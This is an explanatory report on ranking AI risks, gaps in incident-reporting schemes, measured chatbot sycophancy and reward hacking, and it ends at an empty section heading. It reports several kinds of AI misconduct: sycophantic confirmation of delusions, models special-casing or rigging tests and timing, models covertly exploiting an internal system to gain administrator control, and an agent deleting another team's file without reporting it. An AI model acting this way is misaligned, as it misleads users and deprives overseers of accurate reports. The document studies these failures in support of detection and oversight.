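*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ranks 24 risks using the judgments of 272 experts in 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

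For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). An expert who put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would give the risk an average severity of 3.7. The scale defines each level for ten areas of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. More than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic.

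The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
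|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. These percentages should also be treated cautiously because, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

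Saeri and colleagues describe no questions about how hard a risk is to notice or to reverse. Besides severity, the experts rated the vulnerability of seven groups of people and organisations and of 14 sectors of the economy, and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk. They also picked the three risks that worried them most. The severity scale mentions reversibility only for environmental damage, which ranges from "minor, reversible damage" to the irreversible loss of habitats and worse, although "authoritarian lock-in", at the top of the column for democratic norms, implies irreversibility. A power outage across several countries counts as a catastrophe, but the scale doesn't specify how long it must last.

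The omission would matter less if the experts had estimated total harm, which includes harm done before a failure is discovered. Harm over five years is closer to total harm than to harm per day. But nothing in the scale prompts an expert to consider how long a failure would run, and the question excludes any harm that emerges after 2030.

Readers also cannot use the survey's results to re-rank particular failures. The definition of AI misalignment gives reward hacking and deception as examples, but deception also appears under dangerous capabilities. None of the 24 definitions mentions sycophancy. Competitive dynamics is not a failure of any one system. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the survey, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

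### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth when the experts chose their three top concerns. This category covers people trusting AI systems too much or depending on them emotionally. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the experts may care about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

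Insidiousness may partly explain the experts' choices. One expert who chose overreliance wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing" and would be extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depended on it. The same expert deliberately left out more probable risks, such as data leaks, that governance or technical safeguards were likely to reduce soon. Another expert observed that because AI systems are nearly accurate, people grow less suspicious over time and miss the really big errors.

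Considering whether harm can be reversed can also make a risk look smaller. One expert expected enormous AI-driven cyberattacks but thought they were "likely recoverable if we prepare", and compared them with earthquakes in places that know how to rebuild. On the survey's scale, a loss above $100 billion is a catastrophe however quickly people recover.

These are only a few comments, which Saeri and colleagues chose partly because they reflected views that several experts held. They don't report how many experts mentioned silence or reversibility. The two rankings also come from different groups, since every expert could name overreliance as a concern, but only those with expertise in it rated its severity. It would help to ask how long each risk would probably run before anyone able to act noticed it, and how much of the harm would then remain. But the survey was already long, and each extra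 question would have applied to 24 risks.

### What incident reports ask for

Surveys collect opinions about the future, whereas incident databases record past cases. The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts these cases by the harm they caused. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers a system's purpose, the technology it used and how it failed technically. MIT's causal taxonomy classifies problems by whether a person or an AI caused them, whether they were caused intentionally, and whether they arose before or after deployment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a common framework for reporting incidents.

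*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these schemes with the European Commission's reporting template and a later CSET proposal for mandatory reports. The table draws on that comparison and adds the MIT survey's severity scale, which Saeri and colleagues adapted from CSET's framework and from scales by the researcher Simon Mylius.

| Scheme | Time to discovery | Who discovered the failure | Reversibility |
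|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| MIT causal taxonomy | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| MIT survey's severity scale | No | No | Environmental damage only |
| OECD reporting framework | A timeline, but no detection date mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
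| CSET reporting proposal | A timeline, but no detection date mentioned | None mentioned | Yes, as "remediability" |
| European Commission template | Yes, from the start and detection dates | None mentioned | Unclear |

Sidhu and colleagues summarise the schemes and don't list every field, so "none mentioned" suggests that nobody treats these fields as central but doesn't prove that they are missing.

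The European template is the most useful for measuring how hard a failure is to notice, because it has fields for the date an incident started and the date somebody detected it. The time between them is the time to notice, Tn in the formula for yearly loss. The template also has a field for the end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped or was put right. For a radiotherapy machine that gave the wrong dose, those days could be years apart.

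Researchers may never see the dates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the AI Act, companies send their reports to different authorities depending on the type of system, and that those authorities have no mandate to pool or publish them. Publishing only the typical delay for each type of failure would reveal little about any one company and give risk teams a figure they now have to guess.

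A field for who discovered the failure would be just as easy to add. People report a substantial share of incidents that automated monitors miss, and a developer that learns of most failures from its customers has a problem with its monitoring. That problem won't show up in an incident log that contains only the failure and the harm.

Reversibility is harder to record because the answer changes. An early report on Jason Lemkin's deleted database would have described a permanent loss. Sidhu and colleagues suggest leaving remediability optional or asking about it in a follow-up. The follow-up seems better, since people tend to leave optional fields blank.

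### Why news reports favour visible failures

Most public databases don't receive reports from companies. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely mainly on the news. A failure gets into the news only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and tells a journalist who thinks it's worth a story. Lemkin's deleted database made the news because he saw what had happened and posted about it. A chatbot could give thousands of people slightly bad advice without anyone noticing.

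Mengesha and colleagues find that such databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic, diffuse ones. They also warn against treating a rising count as a rising danger, because a raw count mixes three things:

incidents recorded = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If use of a system doubles and journalists become three times as likely to report each failure, the number of recorded failures rises sixfold even though the system is no more dangerous than before. Counts from two years are comparable if the database records the same share of failures in both. A database that consistently records one case in a hundred can show that cases have doubled, though not how many there are. If publicity makes people look harder for failures, the recorded share rises and the trend in the counts becomes misleading.

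Mengesha and colleagues' own test case shows how rough the counts can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among users in the United States. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider patterns, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

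Most of that total seems to come from the three summaries. The news had reported the harm as a handful of tragedies. It was later recorded in tens of thousands of conversations, largely because someone with access to the data counted them. The jump from 2 to at least 10,014 therefore does not measure how much worse chatbots became in a year.

### Ten incidents against eight criteria

Even when people notice a failure, someone has to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. Gomez and colleagues designed a set of criteria for that decision, drawing on the rules for disease outbreaks, banking and cybersecurity, and tested them on ten incidents. The aim was to identify incidents that need an international response. An assessor goes through the criteria in order:

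1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this type of incident, as some do for military uses?
3. Did the AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of the system? Any of these is enough for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If it does, the assessor judges them together.
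5. What type of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others? (The four layers of reversal belong here.)
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that others can share information or help, or discards it. Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert, and three were discarded.

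| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Chatbot conversations that accompanied psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when judged together |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news written with AI | Escalate | Linked cases, cross-border and irreversible |
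| The Pravda network planted disinformation in training data | Escalate | Linked cases, cross-border and irreversible |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
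| Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear. In the last case, OpenAI's internal systems had allegedly flagged the user's violent conversations, so the failure was in how people responded to the warning. The first criterion excludes such cases because the AI didn't cause the shooting. That is reasonable for a register of harm caused by AI, but it means the register omits failures of the checks themselves, which matter for understanding how failures go unnoticed.

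The Grok images and the psychological harm reached escalation only because of the fourth criterion. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but they put the images at level 4 or 5 when judged together. An assessor who scored the images one at a time would discard all of them, because none would reach level 4, however many there were.

That last step requires more judgement than is apparent from the flowchart. When Gomez and colleagues applied the severity descriptions strictly, both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity are also hard to match to descriptions based on deaths and financial losses. A stricter assessor could have discarded both cases, and ten incidents that the designers chose and scored themselves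 are not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

### Harms without a start date

Grouping small cases works if they belong to an episode with a beginning and an end, as the flood of Grok images did. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that are mild in each case, affect a large population and have no definite start or end, such as gradual manipulation and psychological harm from talking to chatbots.

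According to OpenAI, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. This is a count of people at risk, not of people ChatGPT has harmed, since some people in any group that large would have these conditions anyway. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have become ill without the chatbot. The 7 per cent radiotherapy overdose raised the same difficulty, but a physicist could resolve it by measuring the machine's output.

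The criteria also fail for standing conditions because a constant worldwide harm always crosses borders and has a pattern. The assessor must either escalate it every day, until nobody pays attention, or ignore it.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which never falls to zero. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, then set the levels at which someone has to act. An abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution would trigger an alarm.

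Suppose a chatbot has ten million weekly users, and 7,000 of them show signs of a crisis in a typical week. Chance alone would usually move that number by about 84 in either direction. If an update raised it to 7,700, the change would be obvious within a week, even if no single conversation looked unusual.

But if the chatbot had the same fault from the day it was launched, the number would have been 7,700 all along, and the fault would be part of the baseline. A rate that rises 2 per cent a month also never triggers an alarm set at 10 per cent a month, yet it is 60 per cent higher after two years. Gomez and colleagues allow for this slow growth by including sustained increases and fixed thresholds among the possible triggers. The fixed thresholds are essential, and they must reflect how much harm is acceptable, not how much there currently is. Otherwise, a developer whose first model was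 bad is allowed more harm. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed definitions, developers will in effect set their own baselines.

### Laws that wait for harm

Reporting laws have more force than voluntary databases, but most of their triggers require somebody to be harmed first. Of the four outcomes that make an incident reportable under the EU AI Act, only breaches of fundamental rights are a partial exception to this. Companies have 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 to report a death and 15 to report the other outcomes.

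California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues quote its four types:

| Incident under SB 53 | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them | Yes, death or injury |
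| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the risk of catastrophe must have materially increased |

Under the first row, a developer may discover a theft within hours but has no reportable incident until somebody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

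Requiring reports only after harm has advantages. A death is easier to verify than a risk, and a law that covered every worrying event could produce more reports than regulators can handle. A short list of reportable events, like the one for diseases, avoids most of these problems.

SB 53's fourth type is close to such a list, and New York has adopted the same definition for a law that takes effect in 2027. The definition makes concealment itself reportable, which no outcome-based trigger does. But it covers only deception aimed at the developer, so a model that misleads only its users doesn't count. It also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

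The clause also depends on the developer detecting the deception. A company that examines its models closely will find more deception, and so have more to report, than one that barely looks, even if the second company's models are worse. Gomez and colleagues call the wider problem detection asymmetry, meaning that developers are usually the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, but have the least reason to report it. Compulsory reporting addresses their reluctance, but developers still can't report deception they haven't detected.

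## Sycophancy, a failure that users like

People rarely complain when a chatbot tells them they are right, so few cases of sycophancy reach incident logs. A company's satisfaction figures may even improve as the problem gets worse.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people choose an agreeable answer over an accurate one even slightly too often, this stage rewards agreement, though nobody intended it to.

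Many researchers repeat this explanation, but few had checked it against the earlier training stages before Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One test measured social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's self-image, for instance by approving of their behaviour. The models averaged 47 per cent on this test after pre-training, 78 per cent after fine-tuning on examples and 79 per cent after preference training.

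Human approval is therefore probably not the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. It can still make the problem worse, especially if a company also trains on ratings from its own users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), many users reported that the new version praised almost any idea and supported delusions.

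OpenAI's short account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI scores a model's answers during training with several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

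Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet the launch process had no test for it. The company relied on the users' ratings and released the update.

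The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new signal had trained the model to earn. A larger test would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion, with more statistical confidence.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
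| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published its first account |

OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem and two more to correct it. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates.

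The response was probably quick largely because the change was so sudden and extreme. Daily ChatGPT users could compare its answers with those of the week before, which isn't possible for people whose chatbot has always agreed with them a little too much. Steady sycophancy is one of the standing conditions that incident reports handle badly. The rollback also restored the earlier model's milder sycophancy.

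### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this milder kind of sycophancy in 11 models. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The Reddit community had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the potentially harmful actions, which included lying about having sent documents and pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

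These rates cover only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved. For the advice requests, the median model gave 885 such answers, so the rates don't describe everything a user would see. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that models still endorsed actions far more than people did under other ways of counting. It also reports that the GPT-4o model they tested dated from November 2024, five months before the faulty update. That GPT-4o model had cleared people whom Reddit blamed, and the researchers used its replies as the flattering advice in their next experiments.

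### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in eight rounds of live chat with a version of GPT-4o that gave one of those two kinds of reply. The table shows how much approval changed people's answers compared with disapproval.

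| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in different styles | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

On the live chat's seven-point scales, these differences were about one point for being in the right and half a point for repair. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of participants who had read disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving advice.

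Participants also rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. Many called the approving model "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues note in the earlier version that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever model they had used, so a user's impression that a chatbot is objective does not help identify a sycophantic one. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

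The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral adviser. The researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism rather than flattery. Nobody could check who was at fault in the live conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions right after one session, so they are good evidence that a chatbot's approval changes how people see a quarrel, but weaker evidence about how many relationships suffer.

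### Severe cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for more serious harm in real use. The study used Anthropic's models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the models rated whether a conversation could distort the user's view of reality. Severe cases, such as confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, made up 0.076 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

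Conversations distorted reality most often through sycophantic validation, and much less often through outright invention. In one group of severe cases, users believed that people were stalking or spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof. These exchanges typically ran to dozens of messages, with the user building on each confirmation. The 0.076 per cent excludes everyday sycophancy, which is mild on the researchers' scale.

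In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users still held it when the conversation ended. Users' ratings would not have exposed the problem. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort reality got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where the user had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values were rated much lower, probably because many of those people said they regretted it.

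In the same sample of more than 500,000 conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for any of the harms studied rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. These harms included handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to the model. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the share rose. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude became more sycophantic.

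### Newer models and the paired test

A developer can detect sycophancy before users notice it by asking a model about the same claim several times, changing only what the user seems to believe. If the answers change with the user's belief, the model is sycophantic. The developer doesn't need to know whether the claim is true to run this test.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, did this for 18 models with 349 claims and about 32 prompts for each. They had other AI models estimate how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim, then fitted a line for each claim:

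log-odds of the answer = α + β × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so a belief of 50 per cent has a log-odds of zero. The score is 100 times the average β. A score of zero means the user's stance makes no difference to the answer, and 100 would mean the answer moves as far as the user's stance does.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1 in conversation, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 16 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 28. If a model with a score of 28 sounds evenly balanced to a neutral user, it would sound about 65 per cent in favour to a user who seems 90 per cent sure.

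All 18 models did worse when the user set a task instead of asking a question. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, such as a doctor asking for a report in favour of discharging a patient because the symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk". A sycophantic model writes the report without questioning that premise.

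These tests are a serious argument against rating sycophancy as hard to notice, because they are automatic and outsiders can run them on any model they can prompt. OpenAI missed the problem in 2025 partly because its launch process didn't include such a test.

But a developer can easily pick a test that misses sycophancy. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on only 5.3 per cent of topics, the lowest rate of 17 models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) found social sycophancy in 57.4 per cent of cases for the same model in its consumer app. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored zero in 22 of 24 small trials of an older test, which the paper treats as a sign that the test has become too easy.

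The kind of pressure also matters. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) had eleven leading models judge short moral stories, then replayed each exchange with and without a line of pushback from the user. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others only questioned the answer. How far a model gave way to one kind was almost unrelated to how far it gave way to the other (average rank correlation −0.01). A confident opposing opinion shifted GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge shifted them by only 5. Claude Opus 5 did not give way to a stated opinion even on stories where its own verdict was uncertain.

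Developers may also test something other than what the public uses. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts through the consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that most researchers rely on.

| Chatbot | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

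These figures combine four measures, and some of the behaviours they count, such as softening criticism, can be ordinary tact. The clearest measure used 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app than through the developer interface. DeepSeek did it in 82 per cent of cases through the developer interface but 43 per cent in the app, so tests through the developer interface can overstate or understate how sycophantic a model is in the app.

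A user could try the same thing by opening a new conversation and telling the story as the other person would. But few people are likely to do this after hearing that they were right.

### What a rollback leaves behind

OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but this didn't help people who had already followed bad advice. Neither of its accounts of the incident mentions contacting users who had received such advice. They would have been hard to find, since chat records rarely show which answers led somebody to quit a job or end a relationship.

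Some of the effects are reversible. A person can apologise a month late, though the other person may no longer want to hear it. Beliefs are harder to correct when the believer doesn't think anything is wrong, as with most of the Claude users who had adopted a distorted view of reality. Some of those users had already ended relationships, lost money or got into legal trouble. The irreversible effects may include deaths. Yang and colleagues list a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide among the cases that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots.

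Users' dependence on a chatbot can make even the technical fix for sycophancy harder. Yang and colleagues also mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may therefore face complaints from users who rarely complained about the sycophancy.

### Ratings for sycophancy

Everyday agreement and support for delusions need separate ratings, because an average would describe neither.

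| | Everyday agreement | Support for delusions or dangerous decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Severity per conversation | Low | High, possibly fatal |
| Likelihood per conversation | High when people ask about their own conduct | Low, roughly 1 in 1,300 |
| Noticing, for the user | Hard | Hard |
| Noticing, for a developer that tests well | Easy | Moderate |
| Reversing the model's behaviour | Easy after a bad update, otherwise moderate | Easy after a bad update, otherwise moderate |
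| Reversing the effects on people | Moderate | Hard |

The likelihood of 1 in 1,300 comes from one company's chatbot in one week and includes some fabrication that wasn't sycophantic. Noticing severe cases is rated moderate even for a careful developer because these cases tend to build up over long conversations, while most paired tests use a single message. Total severity is the least certain part because nobody has measured the combined harm of everyday agreement, which does little harm each time but reaches far more people than severe cases do.

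The ratings for noticing also assume that the developer runs suitable tests on the product people actually use. A developer that relies on thumbs-up feedback should rate both kinds as hard to notice, because that feedback may improve as the fault gets worse.

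## Reward hacking, a failure that looks like success

OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update got good ratings from users partly because training had rewarded the model for getting them. Reward hacking, the general form of that problem, arises because developers often can't measure what they want from a model, so they train it on something they can, such as the number of tests its code passes.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

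Suppose a children's hospital asks a coding model for a function that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight. The rule is 15 mg per kilogram, up to 1,000 mg. Automatic tests check the function at 10, 20 and 80 kg.

An honest attempt might multiply the weight by 15 but forget the maximum, so it fails the test at 80 kg. Another version does what programmers call special-casing the tests. It returns 150 if the weight is exactly 10, 300 if it is exactly 20, and 1,000 for anything else, without any multiplication.

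| Weight | Correct dose (mg) | Honest version | Special-cased version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (tested) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 20 kg (tested) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 30 kg | 450 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 50 kg | 750 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 80 kg (tested) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The special-cased version passes every test but would overdose almost every child in the hospital. The version without special-casing gives the right dose for everyone under about 67 kg, though it fails one test. If this happened during training, the model would get a higher reward for special-casing and would do it more often.

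Most faults lower a model's test score, which is how developers find them. Reward hacking raises the score, so U, the chance that nobody notices in time, is close to 1 if developers look only at test results.

Real models have found more inventive hacks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes some in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, OpenAI's o3 wrote one that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any answer would match the correct one.

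Hacks like these can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

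### How hacks come to light

A programmer who read the special-cased dose function would see the problem in seconds. METR called the hacks it saw in 2025 "relatively benign" because o3 described its strategies openly and the resulting code usually failed in ways that were easy to spot. Reading the code is a weaker check on long or specialised programs, where a reviewer may need to know the task well to tell a clever optimisation from a trick.

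Other hacks leave nothing suspicious in the output, so finding them takes a second, independent measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The reviewing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

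Rogero also cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to recognise scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The equivalent check for the dose function is a fourth test at a weight the model hasn't seen, such as 30 kg.

Some hacks are discovered only when a model is in use. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit was harmless and easy for users to notice. In a more serious case, OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. According to Rogero, OpenAI found out only when the system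 crashed in early July.

The same hack could therefore get a low detection rating at a company that reads the code and runs hidden tests, and the highest rating at one that only watches the score.

### How often models do it

METR found that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was roughly 30 per cent, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Either way, a likelihood score needs to specify the task as well as the model.

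Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several instructions. o3 planned a hack in 80 per cent of runs both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. It planned one in 95 per cent of runs when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, and in 70 per cent when told the code would help Alzheimer's researchers. With so few runs, these differences could easily be chance. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

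METR's counts are probably too low. It looked for suspicious runs in two ways, by checking for unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods found five hacks in total, but only two of the five were found by both.

High rates continued into 2026. Rogero reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

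*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newest figures, which the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The tests in this section all use different tasks, so their results can't be combined into a trend, but Gray Swan's results suggest that developers can reduce at least the kinds of hacking it tests for.

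### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

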